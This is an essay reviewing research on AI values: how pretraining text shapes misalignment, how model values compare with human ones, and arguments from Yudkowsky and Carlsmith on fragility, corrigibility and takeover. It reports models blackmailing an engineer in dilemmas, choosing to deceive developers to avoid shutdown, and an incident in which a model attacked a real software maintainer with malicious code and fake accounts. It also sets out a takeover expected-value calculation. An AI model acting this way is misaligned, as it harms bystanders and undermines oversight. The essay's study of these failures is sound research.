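Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, tracked how models traded off being informative against being kind over the course of training. They asked models what someone should say about a friend's bad cake, and used a mathematical model of polite speech to estimate how much weight the answers gave to each value. They trained two open models on two sets of human or AI preferences, with two training methods, making eight combinations. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training, but the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preferences or the method.

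The starting models had already had some post-training, so we can't credit all of this lasting influence to pretraining. The values were also easy to change with instructions. Murthy and Qian (2025) report in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* that telling a model to make someone feel good shifted its answers more than similar instructions shift people's.

*Alignment Pretraining* tests the influence of pretraining more directly. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying what they read about AI. It then gave them questions with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving a developer to avoid being shut down:

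| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| The usual internet text | 45% |
| Usual text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Usual text plus about 1% stories and articles on badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Usual text plus about 1% stories and articles on well-behaved AI | 9% |

After both models had the same post-training and were prompted to behave well, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on the usual text. But the post-training used sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, and did not reward the models for succeeding at tasks.

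OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes that missing step. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on some of the same documents, and then trained it by reward on mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The documents still affected answers to questions like those above, though less strongly. In more realistic conversations, models trained on documents about good AI usually scored about the same as those trained on documents about bad AI. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither.

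This suggests that reward training can override what a model read about AI. Scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved as the training went on, so the results don't support the idea that such training always makes models worse. OpenAI cautions that models may behave better when they recognise a test, and that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival's work. They concluded that safety training, then mostly chat, had not covered agents with tools, so the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI behaves in dramatic stories. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

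Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice worked as well as the explained examples with 1/28 as much data, and they also improved behaviour in a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

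Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas the benefits in OpenAI's experiment mostly faded. One likely reason is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless behaviour that the documents encouraged. The two experiments also used different documents and tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

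Pretraining seems to matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover. Later training can quickly change behaviour in the situations it covers, and sometimes in very different ones. None of these experiments tested what happens when a model spends most of its training pursuing outcomes, or keeps learning from them for years after its release. To find out, researchers could give copies of one model steadily larger amounts of reward for success alone, and check after each increase how the copies treat people when this doesn't affect their reward.

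## How closely do the values of current language models match human ones?

The assistants people use today have been through both imitation and training by reward. Researchers compare their values with people's in five main ways:

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaires | What a model says is important | Whether this affects its choices | Strong: large surveys in many countries |
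| Forced choices between outcomes | Which outcomes a model ranks higher, and how consistently | Indifference, because the model has to pick one | Often none |
| Moral and practical dilemmas | Which values win when they conflict | What the model would do if its choice had effects | Mixed: some large surveys, some small groups of volunteers |
| Real conversations | Values a model expresses without a researcher asking | Values that users' requests never bring up | Weak: users have a different role from the assistant |
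| Agent tasks | What a model does | Its reasons, and whether it thinks the situation is real | Rarely any |

### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, since the order can affect the answer.

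The next step was to look for a utility function, a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their version, the value a model places on an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so the chance that it chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 69 percent of the time.

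A model's choices would not fit any such scores if it preferred a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a loop like this, but in the largest models fewer than 1 percent did. The scores also fit larger models' choices better than smaller models', and Mazeika and colleagues could estimate the scores from the models' internal activity. They then asked the models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

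This is good evidence that large models have fairly stable preferences, at least between short descriptions. But we can't infer much from it about whether those preferences are human, because an AI that wanted only paperclips would be consistent too.

The study's best-known results are its exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's choices about different numbers of lives:

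U(N) = a ln N + b

"Utility Engineering", a 2025 paper, estimated how many lives in one country a model valued as much as one life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The size of these rates depends on how sensitive the model is to numbers as well as on its bias. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If that difference is 0.46, the rate is about 1.6 to one when a = 1 and about ten to one when a = 0.2. A small bias can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate if the model is not very sensitive to numbers. People are often insensitive to numbers too. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay about as much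 to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. This method might therefore produce some alarming exchange rates for people as well. Mazeika and colleagues did compare models' political preferences with those of politicians, but they used another language model to simulate the politicians.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o. When the model had to favour one side, its answers again favoured people from some countries over people from others. When the scale included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask the question.

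That seems a little too strong. An indifferent model would split its forced choices evenly, so a consistent bias is still a fact about the model. It could matter if an AI had to decide which of two towns got the only rescue helicopter. But the result undermines Mazeika and colleagues' description of these biases as deeply ingrained, since GPT-4o stopped showing them once it wasn't forced to choose.

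Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a hiring exercise, models rated cover letters written in different cultural styles. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before giving a rating moved their ratings on one dimension, long-term versus short-term thinking, by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. A single set of questions is therefore weak evidence about a model's values, though Khan and colleagues accept that surveys may work in narrower cases.

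### Which values do models share with people?

Many studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Respondents to his questionnaire read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time" (*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, 2025), and rate how similar each person is to them. The standard version scores respondents on ten values, including self-direction (thinking and acting independently), benevolence (caring for people close to you), universalism (caring about everyone and about nature), power and tradition.

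In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave this questionnaire to 47 Americans and ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They also built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 Reddit posts in which people asked for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. Rewording the prompts changed the models' results much less on these dilemmas than on the questionnaire, so the instability that Khan and colleagues found may be less of a problem for concrete choices.

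The average model's values closely resembled the average person's. Across the ten values, their scores correlated at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the dilemmas. On the questionnaire, the models scored highest on self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and low on power, achievement and tradition.

This match is less impressive than it sounds. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that people in most countries put the same three values at the top and power at or near the bottom. A model could get the order roughly right by learning what nearly all human groups have in common. Correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level of the scores, and the models' scores were systematically higher than people's. GPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote the possible actions, so some values may have ranked higher because the actions expressing them were better advice.

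Models were also far more alike than people were. On the dilemmas, every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 or more, even when the models came from different countries. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that range is noise, because each person answered only about 107 dilemmas, while most models answered tens of thousands. This leaves an error of about 3 percentage points in how often a person chose a typical value. But Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast on the questionnaire, and it seems very unlikely that any ten people would agree as closely as these ten models did.

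People also make judgements that express no recognised value, and they did so more often than models in *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares the morals that people and models drew from stories. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, 35.9 percent of the human ones expressed none of Schwartz's ten values, compared with 2.6 percent of the models'. When Gemini labelled them, the figures were 4.8 and 0.1 percent, so the size of the gap depended heavily on the labeller.

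Larger models' values are not clearly closer to human ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text, but this doesn't show that the preferences became more human. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of people, using Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several separate foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from people and from one another, and the differences grew with capability. The two studies disagree about whether models are converging, possibly because they measured different things. Neither gives a reason to expect that scale alone will close the gap with people.

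### Whose values are they?

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about their social, political, moral and cultural values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) gives a good reason for using it: it doesn't assume that people everywhere have the same preferences. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues gave models questions from surveys like this one, and the models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

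Models might still be able to represent other people when prompted to. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested nine open models on 59 countries, and their average accuracy ranged from 54 to 74 percent. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale, while the real countries differed much more. Asking in a language that suited the country usually helped.

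Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. So people in Jordan or Brazil would, on average, be a better guide to what Nigerians think than one of these models answering as a Nigerian. This is the clearest sign of models differing from every human group they were compared with. Part of the distance may come from comparing a model's single answer with a national average, since one person's answers would also be more extreme than an average.

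A model can also match the average human answer without matching how much people's answers vary. If half of a country answers 1 and half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 gets the average right but matches nobody's answer. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) therefore measured the spread of models' answers as well as their accuracy. The models read a description, about 60 words long, of a real World Values Survey respondent, including age, country, religion and general outlook, and predicted that person's answer to a question. The measure of spread is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers, so a perfect score of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

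Ziaei compared language models' answers with 10,000 human survey answers from 12 countries. GPT-4o's answers varied 58 percent as much as the human ones, and Claude Opus 4's varied 60 percent as much. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had trained further on other questions from the survey, was right 57.9 percent of the time, not much better than the 52.6 percent achieved by always giving each question's most common answer. This model's answers had between 70 and 87 percent of the human variation in the Western countries but only 11 percent in Nigeria, where it predicted nearly the same answers for everyone.

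### Base models and the assistants made from them

All the results so far except Ziaei's further training come from finished assistants, so they don't show which values models learned by imitating people and which ones developers added later. To separate the two, researchers have to compare a base model with its post-trained version. This is difficult because a base model continues text and may not answer a question. Liu and colleagues had to train their base models to reply with an option number before they could score the answers.

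Language models have much of their understanding of human values before any fine-tuning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of seven base models and found separate directions for all five of Haidt's original moral foundations. The models must have learned these distinctions by predicting text, though the study's threshold for distinguishing a foundation was only slightly better than chance.

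Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, through a public series of post-training stages called Tulu 3. The last column shows how far the predicted answers were from people's answers as a whole, so lower is better:

| Stage | Share of human spread | Correct predictions | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| After training on sample conversations | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
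| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
| After reward for answers a program can check | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.69 |

The first stage of post-training halved the variety in the model's answers and made it barely more accurate. Of the 16 models Ziaei tested, the base model came closest to the overall pattern of human answers. Some of its variety was probably guesswork, because its wrong predictions about individuals tended to be further off than those of the later versions. Still, the result fits the idea that pretraining teaches a model to portray a population and post-training narrows it to one character.

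That character also seems to belong to a particular social class. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that the base models they tested answered most like Americans who were lower-income, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated, high-income people. The researchers noted that this resembled the makeup of the people who had rated the models' answers. These models are now old, but few later studies have compared base models with their successors across income groups.

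Post-trained models don't get all their opinions from people. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. They trained four base models on sample conversations. One set, WildChat, contained real users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI chatbot, which often declined to take sides. After training on it, a small Llama model's probability of replying neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38. After training on another set, Alpaca, that probability hardly changed, and the model became more supportive instead. Later training on preferred and rejected answers usually made little difference. Some assistants may therefore be even-handed because they imitate an older one.

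Post-training can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. When Liu and colleagues trained models on a lopsided mixture of survey answers, the models' answers became more lopsided than the mixture, even on the training examples. A perfect imitator would have matched the proportions in the data. Letting the models reason before they answered largely prevented the exaggeration.

Two smaller comparisons suggest that the direction of the change depends on the model and the training. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that post-trained Llama and Qwen models were more likely than their base versions to let personal preference override a cultural norm. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) began with a model given extra training on compassion for animals, which scored 60.2 percent on 30 questions about the subject. Ordinary training in helpfulness lowered the score to 35.7 percent. After training in coding instead,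 the score was 65.2 percent, which was not a statistically significant change.

### Values in real conversations

Survey questions cover subjects that a model's users may never raise. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) instead studied the replies that Anthropic's Claude models gave to the public. They took 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept about 308,000 that called for some judgement, not just facts. They then used a language model to list the values expressed in Claude's replies.

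Claude expressed 3,307 different values, and helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common. Others depended on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in about 28 percent of the conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3 percent, usually when the user wanted something harmful.

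These are mostly the values of someone doing a job. A good librarian or bank clerk might express much the same ones at work, and we would learn little from them about what that person loves or fears. The fairest human comparison would be with professionals answering the same requests, but *Values in the Wild* did not include any. Another language model labelled the values, so the study may also have missed whatever such models tend to overlook. Its main advantage is that it shows how values come up in ordinary use, where choices such as those between American and Japanese lives are rare.

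### Do a model's answers predict what it does?

People's stated values are a poor guide to their conduct, so a gap between the two would not by itself make a model less human. Huang, Qin and colleagues found that scores on the questionnaire and the dilemmas had a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. This means one set of scores accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in the other for people and 10 percent for models.

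However, a model that picks an action from a list is still only answering a question. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) argues that multiple-choice tests, especially ones that mention values in the prompt, can miss gaps between values and actions that appear in open dialogue. Earlier studies of these gaps also often lacked a human baseline. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) provides one for a game in which players estimate which target is most likely to be protected and then choose one to attack. People attacked the target they thought best protected 24.7 percent of the time, while an ordinary language model did so almost every time. Training the model on a sample of people's answers lowered its rate to about 24 percent. This gap is between belief and action rather than between values and action, but it shows that a model can be much less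 coherent than people, and that a little training on human answers can fix this in a familiar task.

A much more serious gap appeared in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

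In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the moment before the attack, using simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They edited the model's summary of its progress to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They asked the model about the situation in some runs and let it continue its task in others.

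With about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct instruction reduced attacks far more than the facts that made the attack wrong.

The answers and the attacks came from separate runs, so the model may not have been considering the harm when it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the models they tested explicitly reasoned about harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. Mythos 5 also often claimed, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI. All the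 clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported a conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning, which is also common in humans, and a questionnaire about benevolence would not have revealed it. The researchers suspect that training to complete tasks is responsible, although they had no direct evidence about the training.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case but not the only one. In a second test, eight models faced 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

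| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The study had no human baseline, though a professional security tester who attacked bystanders in most exercises would be very unusual. A low attack rate isn't always a sign of good values. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, not harm. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from better recognition of tests.

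## How close to human values is close enough?

People could ignore any slightly odd advice from a chatbot with slightly odd values, but not a far more capable AI that reshaped the world to suit its own long-term goals. Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, meaning that the future could be worth almost nothing to us if such an AI lacked even one important human value.

An AI with every human value except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An AI that cared about everything except consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation with nobody conscious to enjoy it. Yudkowsky doesn't think every difference would be this bad. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* picks out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities that matter most, and suggests that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three.

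### Does losing one value mean losing everything?

Jessica Taylor thinks human values are partly redundant, so losing one wouldn't necessarily ruin the rest. A trained neural network often still works after losing some of its neurons, and Taylor expects values to behave similarly. Taylor also doubts that boredom is a basic value, since avoiding repetition helps people get other things they want. Avoiding pain is a better candidate for a basic value, because people with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't mind it.

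Much depends on how values combine. Suppose people care equally about ten things, and an AI divides the world's resources among them, giving a share x to each. Here are two ways to score the result:

- Sum: √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀
- Product: x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀

An AI that shares all ten values gives each a tenth of the resources. An AI that lacks one gives nothing to that value and a ninth to each of the others. The sum of the square roots of these shares falls from 3.16 to 3.00, about 5 percent, while the product falls to zero. Taylor's view resembles scoring outcomes by the sum, and Yudkowsky's resembles scoring them by the product. Both could be right about different values. A world without music would be poorer but still good, whereas pleasure seems worth nothing if nobody is conscious of it.

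In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value possible. They consider a model in which a future's value is the product of many factors. With 200 factors, each at 80 percent of its best level, the future would have only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of the best possible value. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model does not allow for futures that are worse than nothing. Forethought's follow-up essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), adds that people can hit a narrow target if they aim at it, just as aeroplanes are common even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. This is less reassuring if a powerful AI is aiming at a slightly different target.

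An AI might have a distorted version of every value instead of lacking one, and redundancy would then help little. Yudkowsky now considers this the more likely problem. He expects current methods to produce goals that roughly match ours in training but would be best satisfied by a world nothing like the one we hoped for.

The general argument is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, a slightly wrong measure of value may agree well with the right one among familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger set, where the two measures may disagree. The option it ranks highest might then be no better for us than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

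The argument works only if the agreement between the two measures breaks down; imperfect agreement is not enough. If the measures followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, choosing the option that scores best on the wrong measure would still achieve, on average, 90 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that nobody has rigorously worked out when to expect this breakdown.

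### An AI that does not run the future

In the same essay, Carlsmith sets out the main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book roughly like this:

1. Current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.
2. The world these systems would most like would be almost worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world.
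4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will do so.

Carlsmith isn't sure about the first step, because AI systems learn human concepts so early, but he finds it plausible that their motives will remain strange. He also accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal, pursued hard enough, would lead to a world of little value. But he thinks this matters mainly for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people would trust to shape the whole future and that would not accept correction.

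Developers could aim instead for an AI that follows instructions, allows people to shut it down or retrain it, and doesn't try to seize power. Researchers call such an AI corrigible. As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a better goal for now, but they expect attempts at it to fail.

An AI with perfect long-term values might still take over, because control of the world would help it achieve good things. So Carlsmith would rely on motives that apply to actions instead of outcomes. For example, an honest person refuses to lie now, even if refusing means they will tell five lies later. An AI could similarly refuse to resist shutdown, even if being shut down prevented it from following instructions in future.

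These refusals could work even if the AI's concepts differ a little from ours. Carlsmith compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most catlike picture possible. The second task probably needs a much more accurate concept of a cat, because it calls for the most extreme example. Image-recognition systems still recognise most new photographs, even though their concepts differ somewhat from ours, which is why carefully altered pictures can fool them but not people. Refusing is more like recognising a cat, since the AI only has to recognise that an action is one it must not take.

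Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI might still refuse to lie in the cases that matter most. Honest people also disagree about some unusual cases, and we don't conclude that one of them is dangerous. Where schmonesty leads to different behaviour, the result may be odd but harmless. To be safe in this sense, an AI must either follow its instructions in the dangerous situations it actually meets or fail in a way that isn't catastrophic.

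Yudkowsky and Soares reply that among an AI's many drives, at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always want more resources. Carlsmith thinks they treat taking over as almost free. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at −30, and dislikes the act itself by 5:

- With a 95 percent chance of success: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 − 5 = 3
- With an 80 percent chance of success: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 − 5 = −3

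With the same values, the AI attempts a takeover in the first case but not in the second. Good security can therefore make up for some imperfection in an AI's values. This helps most while AI systems are not yet overwhelmingly powerful, and Carlsmith hopes that systems at that stage could help people make later ones safe.

### Could the refusals fail too?

Carlsmith concedes that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and that rules will get in the way of those goals. An AI that refuses to lie may seize power without lying, or build a second AI that lies for it. If it dislikes lying only a little, a large enough prize will outweigh that. If the prohibition is absolute, the AI may become so preoccupied with tiny risks of lying that it is no longer useful. Its concept of lying might also stop applying properly as its understanding of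 the world changes. Strange motives make all these failures harder to predict.

One reader of the essay doubted that training could make such refusals more than superficial. The reader argued that people follow moral rules partly because they take an inborn pleasure in thinking of themselves as good. AI developers mostly reward results, so an AI would plan around finishing its task, with the refusals as an outer layer. It would tend to see an operator who might stop it as an obstacle.

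The Mythos 5 incident gives this reply some support. The model seems to have been trying to finish its task, which is a motive people can understand, but that motive overrode whatever reluctance the model had to harm a real person.

Telling the model directly not to attack worked much better than giving it facts about the maintainer, which supports Carlsmith's emphasis on instructions. But the model still attacked in about one in eight runs, which would be far too often if one failure could be disastrous. Carlsmith thinks people could cope with occasional failures if most copies of an AI remained willing to help, but copies that shared a weakness could all fail together.

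Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have many more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. This would make new situations less different from those the AI had already faced, but its first real opportunity to seize power would still be new to it.

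Carlsmith is right that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs something like the claim that refusals are as fragile as long-term goals. Nobody has yet shown this, or shown that refusals are robust at that level of ability. Carlsmith himself calls it "an extremely scary situation" if AI systems have alien motives by default, and wants researchers to find a better method before anyone builds superintelligence.

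### Would human values be safe with that much power?

The economist Robin Hanson has criticised people who fear AI because its values may differ from ours, since the values of future humans may differ from ours too. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith follows this up by asking whether people's values are fragile relative to one another. The extremal Goodhart argument is not specific to AI. If an agent that pursues slightly different goals hard enough creates a worthless world, the same should be true of people whose values differ slightly.

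People's values vary a great deal, as Huang, Qin and colleagues found with their everyday dilemmas. The differences could grow if people took their principles to extremes. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then run to opposite ends of the Bay Area. Most moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But taken to extremes, one system might lead to a universe filled with blissful rats, and another to people singing hymns for ever.

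Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future in which everyone lived inside machines that gave them perfect experiences. Yudkowsky uses such a future as an example of losing almost everything of value. If the friends still held this view after long reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards an AI that wants only paperclips. People also want things for themselves and their families, so even two people with the same character can want incompatible futures. By the same reasoning, nobody could trust even their own future self, since reading a book might change what they care about.

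Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip-making AI would. This may be because people would agree after enough reflection, though he calls that a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. It could also be because people are much more like one another than like AI systems. Neither explanation settles how much difference in values would be too much.

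Societies function without everyone having the same values, and they rely partly on preventing any one person from imposing theirs. Ordinary human kindness developed among people who needed each other and could punish bad behaviour, so we have little evidence of whether it would last without those conditions. An AI that faithfully copied an ordinary person would probably want status, favour its friends and resist being shut down or retrained. Cohen and Hutter's argument that even most tyrants want subjects gives some reason to think humanity would survive under such an AI, but no reason to think people would be free. A million copies of one person would also share the same blind spots, so they would be less able to correct one another than a million different people.

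*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues more hopefully that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. It adds that such systems would need good social motives, which nobody yet knows how to code. The comparison with people also works best if the AI systems face similar limits.

Spreading power among many AI systems might help. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that population growth adds people with different values and reduces everyone's share of power. Yet a person among 8 billion isn't obviously worse off than one among 800 million, so adding powerful agents with other values doesn't always make things worse for us. Carlsmith agrees that a balance of power matters but doesn't think it is enough. If one AI wanted staples and another wanted thumbtacks, people might be too weak to bargain with either,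 so some of the power has to belong to agents who care about people.

An AI that cared at least a little about what others value would avoid some of the problem, because it would leave room for goals it doesn't share. But Carlsmith suspects that the right kind of niceness may itself be a narrow target.

### Do evolved values deserve to be copied?

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use this example to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. In these arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those values were correct.

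Some of these arguments apply only to specific attitudes, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others, such as those of the philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street, apply to morality as a whole. If the broadest versions were right, nobody could say what values an AI should have. Telling the AI to do whatever is truly right would not help, because deciding to aim for that is also a value judgement.

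One response is that moral facts depend on human attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. If so, evolution could not have misled us about them in the same way. Dale and Saad think this helps only partly, since we might give up some of our moral beliefs if we fully understood where they came from.

The limited arguments are more convincing. If people favour their own group because ancestral groups competed, that is a reason to hesitate before building the same bias into an AI. But an evolutionary origin alone doesn't discredit a value, because love for one's children also evolved. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that learned to reject favouritism might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

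These arguments matter for imitation even if they are all unsound, because a capable AI that had behaved well might be persuaded by one and stop. Dale and Saad describe a dilemma for developers who hope to prevent this by imitation. If the people an AI imitates don't respond well to debunking arguments, the AI won't learn to respond well either. Imitating experts is also difficult, because experts disagree, there are few examples to learn from, and nobody can easily check how the AI applies those examples to new arguments.

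Dale and Saad doubt that training a very capable AI to ignore all such arguments would work. If developers instead train it to respond to some of them, it may put off thinking an argument through until after its release, when it can respond as it prefers. Dale and Saad compare such an AI to a child with a strict religious upbringing who puts her doubts aside until she is free to explore them. They recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little, because a wrong change could make a safe AI dangerous, and a correct one would not be enough to fix an AI that was already dangerous.

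Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. If each of three members would wrongly approve a harmful action 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve it only once in 1,000 times. But the models in Huang, Qin and colleagues' study ranked values almost identically on the dilemmas, so models with different instructions might still make the same mistakes. Dale and Saad accept that a parliament would be poorly suited to tasks such as driving, where doing nothing can be dangerous.

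*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* uses evolution in almost the opposite way, by defining human values as whatever evolved adaptations people have for preferring some outcomes to others. These include a liking for flowers, warm weather and honesty, along with compromises that allow people to live together. For example, a person may want all the money in every bank vault but also accept that most of it belongs to others. The definition describes what people value without claiming they are right to value it, so debunking arguments don't undermine it, though they could still undermine the decision to build an AI that serves those values.

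On this proposal, evolved preferences only partly rank outcomes. For example, they clearly put a free society and a close-knit one above human extinction, but may not rank the two societies against each other. An AI could prefer either society and still be aligned, as long as it ranked extinction below both. This allows much more room for error than Yudkowsky's view, although an AI could still go badly wrong on questions that evolved preferences don't settle.

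The proposal has trouble with drives that no longer suit our surroundings, such as a craving for sugar. For these, it relies on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, which is close to the definition it was meant to replace. It also depends on future AI systems to complete the science of evolutionary psychology, much of which, by the proposal's own account, still consists of plausible guesses.

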